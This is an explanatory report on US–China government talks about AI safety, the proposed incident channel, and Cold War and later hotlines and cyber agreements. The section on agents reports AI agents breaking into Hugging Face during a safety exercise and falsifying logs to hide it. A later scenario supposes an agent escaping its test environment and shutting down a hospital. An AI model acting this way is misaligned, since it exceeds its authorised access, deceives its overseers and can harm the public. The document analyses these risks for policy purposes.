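# US–China government talks on AI safety and the emergency channel for AI incidents

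## Why the two governments want a way to talk about AI incidents

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2024 their governments have held official talks about its dangers, with long gaps between them. In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents (the *incident channel*), and officials from both sides opened talks on AI's risks and benefits (the *AI dialogue*). By early December 2026 the governments had published very little about either, and neither had published a definition of an "incident" or named the offices at each end of the line. After the two leaders met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting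 contains that understanding, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

The two governments use different terms for the same things. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of the September results, includes an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", in both terms. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

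### Agents, cyberattacks and weapons

An *AI agent* carries out a task by itself over many steps, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Somebody gives the agent a goal, its model picks an action (such as running a program or opening a website), ordinary software performs the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next one. Usually nobody approves each step. That is much of the point of having an agent, but it also lets the agent do things its operators neither intended nor allowed. An agent that does so is called a *runaway agent*. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that in 2026 nearly 700 agents built with models from the US company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

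A cyberattack breaks into computer systems or disrupts them. It is *AI-enabled* when AI does a substantial part of the work, such as finding the weak point, writing the code that exploits it or moving from one machine to the next. Using a chatbot to correct the spelling in a fraudulent email would not qualify. An attack can be AI-enabled whether or not a person ordered it, so the term covers both the Hugging Face break-in and ordinary espionage with better tools. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that US officials suspect hackers with links to China of getting into the systems of several US agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. The hackers are suspected of using Artex, a tool that automates attacks and lets its users target several organisations in quick succession. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that Beijing opposes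 hacking and the use of cybersecurity to smear China, according to HotNews.ro's Romanian account of the story, *Sistemele informatice ale mai multor agenţii americane, sparte cu instrumente AI*.

An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that finds and strikes a vehicle by itself after a soldier launches it towards a stretch of road is an autonomous weapon, but a drone that a pilot steers onto a tank by video link is not. Militaries also use a good deal of AI outside weapons, to sort intelligence or recommend a course of action to an officer, who makes the decision. Both governments say they want *human control*, meaning that a person makes or can stop a given decision, but governments differ on how much this requires.

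### Three kinds of event

If AI does serious damage in one of the two countries and the evidence points to the other, the damage could have several causes. A government may have ordered an attack using AI. Criminals or terrorists may have misused AI without government backing. Or an AI system may have caused the damage accidentally by acting outside its instructions.

The accident is the newest of these possibilities. Robert Trager, who co-directs an Oxford University initiative on AI governance, wrote in Foreign Affairs magazine that the most worrying cyberattack of 2026 was carried out by the OpenAI agents, not by a state, terrorist or ordinary criminal. A Bulgarian news site summarised his essay in *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*.

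Not all experts and officials divide the risks this way. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that she saw two categories: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, prefers a scheme from the *International AI Safety Report*. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) lists its categories as misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and "systemic" risks, in which Xiao includes the effects of AI on jobs and children. The scheme does not include deliberate attacks by states, and neither does the list that Bessent gave the broadcaster CNBC in September. According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, the leading dangers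 Bessent named were uncontrollable agents and non-state actors, including those who operate in cyberspace.

This is probably deliberate. Intelligence services on both sides routinely break into foreign networks, and neither government is likely to discuss that work in safety talks. Their interests overlap on the other two kinds of event. Bessent said in May that the talks would seek "best practices" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, Semafor reported. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should work together against the misuse and abuse of AI and keep the technology under human control, according to *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. A contributor to DigiChina, a Stanford University forum, likewise saw a real incentive for Beijing to support a protocol on misuse, the escalation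 of cyberattacks and crisis communication in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

So the talks mostly concern criminals and accidents. But a victim can't tell which category an event belongs to until the cause is known, and an accident can look just like a state attack, which the lists leave out.

### From accident to retaliation

Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that injure people or do heavy economic damage. Chan's example, in VOA's report, was a hospital forced to close by a cyberattack that an AI system launched by accident. Such an attack could involve both countries, for example if the hospital were in Shanghai and the system were an agent from a laboratory in California.

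1. The laboratory is testing the agent. The agent finds a way out of its test environment and, in pursuit of a goal that has nothing to do with China, gets into the hospital's network and disables it.
2. Chinese investigators find traffic from American servers, a skilled intrusion and logs that do not add up. All of this fits an American attack at least as well as it fits an accident.
3. Patients are in danger and other hospitals may be next. A proper investigation would take weeks, and the leadership wants an answer today.
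4. China retaliates, perhaps by disabling something of similar value in the United States.
5. Washington may not have heard from the laboratory at all. Its officials see an unprovoked attack and now face the same decision that Beijing faced at step 3.

Xiao warns that an AI system's erroneous warning, misclassification or unintended cyber action could look like deliberate hostility, and that a government with little time and information might retaliate before it learned the truth. Xiao rightly treats distrust as a large part of this danger. When an OpenAI agent breached Australia's health data portal, Australia, a close US ally, had little reason to suspect an American operation, but China would have had plenty of reason to suspect one in the same position.

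The country where the accident began also has to reassure the other. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way (quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Bessent gave a similar reason for the AI dialogue in a speech on 10 November, saying it was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

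Governments worried about misread accidents long before AI, but AI makes incidents unfold faster. A tool like Artex can move through several targets while the defenders are still working on the first. Those who must respond are also under pressure to speed up. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. Liao said that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that present-day AI can speed up escalation in a nuclear crisis and overwhelm decision-makers with information, even if no one acts with malice.

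AI also makes it harder to work out who carried out a cyberattack and whether a government ordered it, which is known as *attribution*. Investigators often recognise a group of hackers by its tools and habits, but an agent that writes new tools for each job may not leave these traces. Knowing which model was used would not show who was responsible either, since anyone can download many of the best Chinese models. Xiao notes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the Hugging Face break-in. An attacker could have downloaded the same model and run it from anywhere.

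If a runaway agent carries out an attack, no one ordered it. A government could truthfully deny ordering the attack even though a company on its territory had built and launched the system. The government might also be slow to find out. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which governments have the authority to manage a crisis but much of the knowledge about frontier AI is held by companies, universities and specialist groups.

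The nearest public case to an escaped AI agent or a weapon choosing its own target is a false intelligence report produced with AI. CNN reported that in the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to produce a report indicating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. CNN relied on its own sources for the account (Campbell, 2026, *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*). Biddle stresses that the model was under direct human supervision throughout, so that supervision did not prevent the military from preparing to act on a false report.

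That is one case, and it does not follow the sequence above. Liao, who takes the danger seriously, told VOA that there are still no concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war. The argument for a channel therefore rests on plausible reasoning and a few alarming incidents. This may be enough to justify a telephone line, which costs little and does not limit either side's forces, but it would be weak support for anything that required either side to make concessions.

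### Hotline, duty, dialogue, treaty

Journalists often call the incident channel a hotline. Strictly, a hotline lets one government reach the other quickly in a crisis, but having one does not by itself oblige either government to use it.

A *notification duty* goes further by committing each government to warn the other whenever an event passes an agreed level of seriousness, the *notification threshold*. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on the threshold. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

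In a *regular dialogue*, officials meet on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The two militaries already have one about encounters at sea and in the air. They met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November, where they reviewed how each side had followed the agreed rules of behaviour and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Such meetings are too slow for an emergency, but they can settle beforehand what a warning should contain and who should receive it.

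Hotlines, notification duties and dialogues are *confidence-building measures*, which lower the risk of misjudgement without changing either side's forces. An *arms control treaty* limits what the parties may build or do, and each party will want a way to check that the other complies. Almost nobody expects an arms control treaty for AI soon. Chan called one "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times. Before the May summit, experts warned that any talks on an arms control agreement would be full of suspicion because neither side fully understands or controls the technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

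Apart from the dialogue, it is unclear which of these Trump and Xi agreed to in September. Xinhua listed a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", which could be just a hotline. In November, Bessent described a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. That sounds closer to a duty to notify, though The Straits Times reported no threshold for alerts and no penalty for failing to give them. Xiao had suggested a more modest start, with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies that could grow into a fuller crisis mechanism as the dialogue matured.

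### Who does the talking

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. *Track 1* talks are between officials, who can commit their governments. *Track 2* talks are between private experts, such as academics and company scientists, who can speak more freely because they cannot commit their governments. *Track 1.5* talks bring officials and private experts together. The distinction matters more for AI than for most subjects because so much of the expertise is outside government. Xiao writes that many of the technical questions about AI misuse already come up in Track 2 meetings, and that the main obstacles are political. Xiao adds that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and proposes virtual platforms or meetings in third countries.

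The AI dialogue is a Track 1 (government-to-government) dialogue run by economic officials. Bessent leads for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China, according to a Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. He Lifeng is also China's lead official for economic and trade affairs with the United States, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). The two sides held their first AI dialogue in September within their regular trade consultations, according to a Chinese Ministry of Commerce announcement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries' armed forces are working on a memorandum about crisis communication, which Xinhua lists separately from the AI items. Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure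 would have to reach both countries' leaders quickly.

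## Hotlines and cyber agreements before AI, 1963 to 2023

The incident channel has many predecessors. Washington and Moscow spent half a century setting up hotlines to warn each other of dangerous events, and in 2013 they extended them to cyberattacks. Washington and Beijing began setting up their own in the late 1990s and have had much more trouble getting calls answered.

### Washington and Moscow

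During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a hotline in June 1963. Their *Memorandum of Understanding* required each government to keep its end running and to deliver any message promptly to its leader. The hotline was a teletype circuit between the Pentagon and the Kremlin, not a red telephone, as the US Army explains in *Maintaining the 'Hotline'*. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and each side supplied the other with machines that could print its own alphabet.

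The United States wanted to reserve the hotline for emergencies, such as a military crisis that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy, according to FAS's account of the negotiations. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, by mistake. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the US carrier aircraft heading towards the fighting were only going to investigate.

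The hotline let the leaders talk but did not oblige them to. Under the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), each government must notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. Because this includes unexplained incidents, a government can't wait until it has found the cause. It must also notify the other side if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if somebody interferes with those systems, whenever this could lead to war. Each side must also announce any launch of a missile that will leave its territory in the other's direction. Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline.

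The 1971 agreement sets a threshold for notification, but each government decides for itself whether an event has passed it, and there is no penalty for failing to notify the other.

### A line for routine messages

In the early 1980s, a working group led by US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner pushed for a more ambitious arrangement, with centres in Washington and Moscow that would watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident, stay in touch during nuclear terrorism and host discussions of nuclear doctrine. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes a much narrower result. According to CIA reports from the negotiations, the American side had proposed various roles for the centres, but the Soviet side insisted on keeping them strictly nuclear.

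The two governments signed the agreement in September 1987, and the centres opened the following April. The American one is in the State Department and the Russian one in the Ministry of Defence. They exchange the notifications that arms control agreements require and have no role in managing crises, according to the State Department's notes on the 1987 agreement. A protocol to the agreement requires the two sides to settle the scope and format of these notifications in advance. Either side may also send other messages as a gesture of goodwill.

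The fixed formats account for much of the system's usefulness. Staff at the American centre translate incoming messages at once and pass them to the relevant agencies, and they test the line with a human contact every two hours. Zhukov and Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of the New START treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, point out that the notifications are in effect authorised beforehand, so no senior official has to make a telephone call each time.

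The centres were also useful for a message that had no set format. On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on a higher alert, which Russia could have misread. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centres to tell Moscow that the alert was a response to the emergency and not directed at Russia.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with Norwegian scientists' launch of a research rocket in 1995. The scientists had told the Russian Foreign Ministry in advance, but the notice never reached the officers running Russia's early warning system. For several minutes President Boris Yeltsin and the top commanders considered whether to activate their "nuclear briefcases". Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that the Russian centre would have got the notice to the right people. That seems likely, since the centre is part of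 the Defence Ministry, but nobody can test it. They also concede that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented an escalation.

The centres have clearly kept working. In 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States sent 1,182 notifications under New START and received 891, about as many as in earlier years. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, and the United States alone kept sending notifications until June. Both sides promised to keep announcing ballistic missile launches, and the operators still exchanged test messages several times a day.

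### The first cyber hotline

In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to use the same centres for cyber incidents. The White House's fact sheet, *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*, lists three links at different levels. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical details of malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory. The risk reduction centres would carry formal inquiries about incidents of national concern. In a crisis, the White House cybersecurity coordinator could speak to the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council over a secure voice line. The stated purpose was to keep a misunderstood cyber incident from causing a crisis, and Bessent later gave a very similar reason for the AI dialogue.

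The United States first used this "cyber hotline" in the autumn of 2016, over Russian interference in the US presidential election. A senior official told NBC News that the United States sent a message through the risk reduction centres on 31 October, warning that "international law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace". The Senate Intelligence Committee later counted eight messages, four from each side, of which only three were substantive. The United States described the activity and then supplied more technical information. Russia denied any connection with it and replied that it had been a victim of some of the same activity.

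The line worked in the narrow sense that the equipment functioned and both sides answered. But the United States was using it to make an accusation, and a government that has ordered an operation has good reason to deny it. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, told the committee that she saw the message mainly as a way to answer Russia's frequent complaint that Washington did not use official channels. The administration believed Obama had already delivered the warning when he met Putin in September.

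### Washington and Beijing

The first agreement between the American and Chinese militaries, signed in 1998, set up a consultation mechanism for military maritime safety rather than a hotline. It provides for annual meetings of two or three days, with each delegation led by an admiral or general, and for working groups of specialists between those meetings. Both sides must agree on the agenda. Either side can ask for a special meeting about a particular concern, but the other must consent.

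Such a mechanism was of little use on 1 April 2001, when a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea. The fighter crashed, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing at a military airfield on China's Hainan island. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001). Washington did not at first know their condition. A US diplomat recalled in an account published by ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomatic history, that the collision was CNN's lead story before the embassy in Beijing could report back. Two US military attachés and a consul went to Hainan to seek contact with the crew, who were "still out of touch with us", a spokesperson said in *U.S. Diplomatic Team Seeks Contact With Navy Plane Crew* (2001). China was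 already demanding an apology when American officials first saw the crew on 3 April, PBS (2001) reported.

A telephone line would not have settled the two governments' disagreement about who caused the collision, but with one, Washington might have learned sooner that the crew were alive. The militaries also fell behind on their annual meetings. They held only their third in April 2002, more than four years after signing the agreement, according to the State Department (2002).

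The United States proposed a direct military line with China in 2003. The two heads of state had been connected by a direct line since the late 1990s, but China's armed forces had no such link with any other country, AFP reported in a story carried by SpaceWar. The two sides agreed on the Defense Telephone Link in February 2008 after years of talks, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call that April and congratulated China's new defence minister on the appointment, according to *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008).

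The link is really a way to make an appointment. The two militaries later wrote down the procedure in an annex on crisis notification, which the USC US-China Institute has published:

1. The side that wants to talk sends a written proposal. It names the caller and the person it wants to reach, gives the reason and suggests a time.
2. Normally it gives 48 hours' notice. In a crisis it need not give any.
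3. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, and may say no.
4. If the official requested is unavailable, either side can propose somebody else, including somebody more junior.
5. The two sides should preferably complete the call within 48 hours of the proposal.

The whole arrangement is voluntary. Even if both sides follow it, a government could wait a full day during a crisis before learning that the other will not talk.

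In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded a US surveillance ship in the South China Sea and demanded that it leave. The Americans called the Chinese military on the hotline. "No one answered. It just rang," Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, recalled in an Associated Press report published by Fortune, *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon* (2023). Officials from the two militaries spoke roughly 24 hours later. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, said Chinese staff would answer test calls and thank the Americans for holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, he said, they would promise to call back once their leadership was ready, but did not.

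Beijing does use these lines when it wants to talk. General Joe Dunford, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Chinese general Fang Fenghui held a video call at China's request, according to DoD News' *Dunford, Chinese Military Leader Speak via Video Teleconference*.

In November 2014 the two militaries signed two memoranda, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done* (Zhou, 2015), by a fellow of the Chinese military's main academy, called the rules for encounters the first confidence-building measures the two militaries had managed to conclude. A supplement of September 2015 added rules for encounters between aircraft. The rules are not binding, and pilots should follow them "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", a phrase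 that The Diplomat (2015) singled out. The Diplomat (2014) had welcomed the original memorandum but doubted that it would prevent every incident, because it did not resolve the two countries' basic disagreement. The United States sends reconnaissance flights close to China and regards them as lawful, and China wants them to stop. Rules against accidental collisions do little to stop a pilot who has orders to come close. In October 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

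### August 2022 and February 2023

Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China, which claims the island, responded with eight countermeasures (Foreign Ministry, 2022). Three cancelled talks between regional commanders, the yearly defence policy talks and the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. The other five suspended cooperation in areas such as drugs and climate change. The Foreign Ministry called the measures justified and not excessive (Wang, 2022, *China cancels range of US exchanges after slapping sanctions on Pelosi*).

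The telephone link was not on the list, but China had cancelled the defence policy talks, where the two militaries were supposed to review the past year's calls and discuss how to use the link better.

Six months later an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington considered it a spy balloon, and Beijing maintained that it was a civilian weather-research airship that had blown off course. Immediately afterwards, on 4 February 2023, the Pentagon requested a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, according to *China refused call with Pentagon chief on day of balloon downing* (AFP, in The Vibes, 2023). China refused the request this time, rather than leaving it unanswered.

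An earlier failure gets less attention. While the balloon was still drifting over the United States, senior American diplomats asked their Chinese counterparts about it and at first got no answer, according to a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Beijing then gave out information slowly, apparently because it did not think the balloon was a big issue. If the Chinese account was true, China could have explained the accident within hours, but by the time Austin asked for a call, the United States was the side that had something to explain.

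Military contacts resumed only after Xi met President Joe Biden in November 2023. *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* (Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that the defence policy talks resumed in January 2024. According to Global Times, the maritime talks and a working group on crisis communication were both meeting by November 2026.

### Why Beijing leaves a line unanswered

The Chinese Defence Ministry said it refused Austin's call because the United States had used force against a civilian airship. In doing so, its spokesperson Tan Kefei said in a statement quoted by China Daily, the United States had "failed to establish the required atmosphere for dialogue". American officials tend to think that talking matters most when relations are at their worst, but Tan treated a conversation between ministers as something the other side has to earn by behaving properly. Beijing regarded the shooting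 as a wrong, and accepting the call would have suggested that it was a misunderstanding to clear up.

Chinese leaders also distrust hotlines in general, seeing them as a way for Americans to provoke China and then talk their way out of the consequences, Fortune reported. China took a similar position on nuclear weapons in an August 2023 paper, quoted by Gottemoeller and Zhukov, which put "crisis prevention" ahead of "crisis control" and condemned the hypocrisy of creating crises while calling for lower risks. On this view, US reconnaissance flights near the Chinese coast are themselves the problem, and a hotline that makes them safer only helps them continue.

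The Cold War origins of these measures were another obstacle. China long opposed an agreement on military encounters because it implied that the two countries were adversaries like the United States and the Soviet Union, according to a Wall Street Journal report that US Pacific Command summarised. By 2014 that objection had weakened enough for China to sign one.

The way China makes decisions may matter just as much. Its political leaders consult slowly and collectively. A general has little freedom to settle things with a foreign counterpart on the spot, and the person who answers the telephone has even less. This would explain Sedney's experience without any ill will on the Chinese side. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, gave a less charitable explanation, telling senators in February 2023 that Beijing opened and closed channels to show pleasure or displeasure. The August 2022 list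 fits Ratner's explanation well because it was explicitly a punishment, but the unanswered calls could fit either explanation.

China does accept some notification arrangements. Gottemoeller and Zhukov note that it has an agreement with Russia on announcing ballistic missile launches, and that it exchanges military data with Russia and three Central Asian states under two agreements from the 1990s. These notices follow a schedule or a known trigger, so officials don't have to decide during a dispute whether to take a call from the other side.

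### The 2015 cyber agreement

The agreement that Obama and Xi announced in September 2015 went further than any of these lines because it was meant to stop a certain kind of hacking. Each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support hacking that stole trade secrets or other confidential business information to give companies a commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, such as the recent hack of the US government's personnel office, which took the records of more than 21 million people and which American officials linked to China.

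The two presidents also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime that would meet twice a year. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security led the US side, and China's police and state security ministries took part. The ministers were to review how quickly and how well each country answered the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Officials could use a new hotline to escalate problems with these requests. The hotline was for law enforcement agencies, so a military emergency would have needed another channel.

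The best-known count of suspected Chinese hacking before and after the agreement comes from FireEye, an American security company that followed 72 groups it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. It saw about 60 break-ins by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016, but the decline had begun by the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement.

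FireEye therefore attributed much of the decline to other causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which probably made it harder for military hackers to earn money on the side. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese officers with stealing commercial secrets (China responded by suspending an earlier working group on cyber issues), and in the weeks before Xi's visit the US government was openly considering sanctions. Hacking may also have fallen less than the count suggests. A security company can count only the break-ins it detects, and many analysts believe the work moved from the military to more skilled hackers connected with the Ministry of State Security.

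American officials later concluded that China was breaking the pledge, as Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said in November 2018. The following month, the Justice Department charged two Chinese men it linked to the Ministry of State Security. It accused them of breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems in order to reach those firms' data. China denied the accusation. According to the Los Angeles Times, the US government now believes the cyber agreement put American companies at a disadvantage.

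The agreement probably strengthened a decline already under way, with an effect that lasted a year or two. The threat of sanctions probably did more than the dialogue or the hotline. Even so, the agreement is the only case here in which Beijing accepted a limit on what its hackers could do, and it did so when refusing seemed likely to bring sanctions.

### When governments use a channel

Governments have used these lines most successfully to explain their own actions. Johnson in 1967 and Armitage in 2001 both told Moscow that a visible American move was not aimed at it. The United States gave up almost nothing by sending this message, and Moscow had good reason to want it. Accusations have been much less successful, as in the 2016 exchange with Moscow.

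A warning about a runaway agent would also be an explanation, but a more painful one to give. Johnson and Armitage had no failure to admit, while a government whose company had lost control of an agent would be admitting one to a rival, possibly before understanding it. The 1971 agreement requires this kind of admission for nuclear weapons, but none of the episodes above tested that requirement. The closest case between the United States and China was the balloon, if China's account of it is accepted, and China was slow to explain.

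The links also differ in who is allowed to send and answer messages. At the risk reduction centres, a duty officer can do both, because Washington and Moscow agreed years ago on what a message would contain. A Chinese officer who answers the Defense Telephone Link has to ask the leadership before responding, and the leadership may be angry. The American and Russian operators get practice from thousands of routine notifications a year. Washington and Beijing have never had that kind of traffic, so almost every serious call between their militaries has been an exception that needed senior approval.

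## The first official AI talks, from Woodside to Lima, 2023 to 2024

Private experts from the two countries began discussing military AI more than four years before their governments did. In October 2019 the Brookings Institution and the Tsinghua University centre where Xiao works began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings, helped to lead it. The two groups met in Beijing, then in Munich, and then online after the pandemic stopped travel. They kept the discussions confidential until December 2020, when Fu and Allen (2020) each wrote an account in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*.

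The experts discussed whether some targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, perhaps through "AI-free zones", and whether some kinds of data should be off limits for training them. They also considered an agreement not to corrupt each other's training data, since doing so could teach a weapon to mistake civilian targets for military ones. The Chinese side proposed grading weapons on a five-level scale from semi-automated to fully automated, to clarify the human role at each level. Fu and Allen report no agreed list of forbidden targets or data. The two groups agreed that international law applies to AI-enabled weapons, that people should oversee or control them, and that the talks should continue. Allen noted that these were the experts' views and not necessarily their governments'.

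Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published in the spring of 2024, a few weeks before the first official talks, reports a common understanding that humans must control and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed much the same principle that November.

The experts in the dialogue also wrote parallel glossaries, which China Daily, paraphrasing the American participant Colin Kahl, called a shared glossary. In Munich in February 2024 they compared the two governments' published definitions of six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems", without trying to merge them. Brookings (2024) published the American glossary that August. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the aim was to understand why the two sides define things differently. "Loss of control", meaning that people can no longer direct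 or oversee an AI system, seems to have been added late. The teams exchanged definitions of nine AI risk terms in February 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), and it was probably one of them. By then the two governments had tried to discuss the subject in Geneva.

A second private channel was open by 2024. Microsoft's former research chief Craig Mundie and former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers led the American side, and the Chinese group included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington. CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024) describes the August meeting as candid.

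### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, south of San Francisco, and each government then published its own summary, called a *readout*. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, which commits the two governments to holding talks to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety".

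China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said only that the presidents had agreed to establish the AI talks and did not mention risk or safety, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023). He listed the talks under global governance, after several lines on climate change. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the result modest and said the form and substance of the talks remained unclear.

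According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and Wang seemed serious at Woodside about setting up an emergency channel for AI. Neither government's readout mentions one.

### Geneva, May 2024

BusinessLIVE (2024) reported that US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold the first formal meeting. American officials then tried to lower expectations, telling reporters that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of AI and were not seeking a joint statement or research cooperation. One official said in Breaking Defense (2024) that US technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". Those policies include export controls that limit China's access to advanced AI chips.

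China had other reasons to attend. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that Beijing expected to gain insight and influence from international discussions of AI, and wanted to show that it was a responsible power.

The delegations met on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra of the US National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. Neither government listed officials from its defence ministry.

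The White House (2024) published its readout the next day. Yang's department posted China's readout on its social media account, and the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs translated it.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of the meeting | "candid and constructive" | in-depth, professional and constructive |
| What AI should be | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "beneficial, safe, and fair" |
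| Who should govern it | a "global consensus", with no institution named | an international framework, with the United Nations in the leading role |
| Complaint | misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China) | American "restrictions and pressure" |
| What comes next | keep lines of communication open | carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Each government's readout included its own complaint but not the other's. PBS reported that the White House did not explain what misuse it meant. Neither readout mentioned nuclear weapons or the possibility of people losing control of an AI system, although the United States had asked for a meeting about the risks of advanced AI.

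Two years later, four people who had attended told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation had arrived with high hopes, despite what its officials had said to reporters. They said the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) gives a similar account and adds that in 2024 Washington rejected "chips for safety", a deal in which the United States would have eased its chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety.

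American officials disagree about why the Chinese side was so dismissive. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks the dismissiveness was mostly sincere. He believes Chinese officials were interested in using AI across the economy, so losing control of a far more advanced system seemed abstract to them, and they tended to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was so unaware of the risks, because its researchers watch American AI closely.

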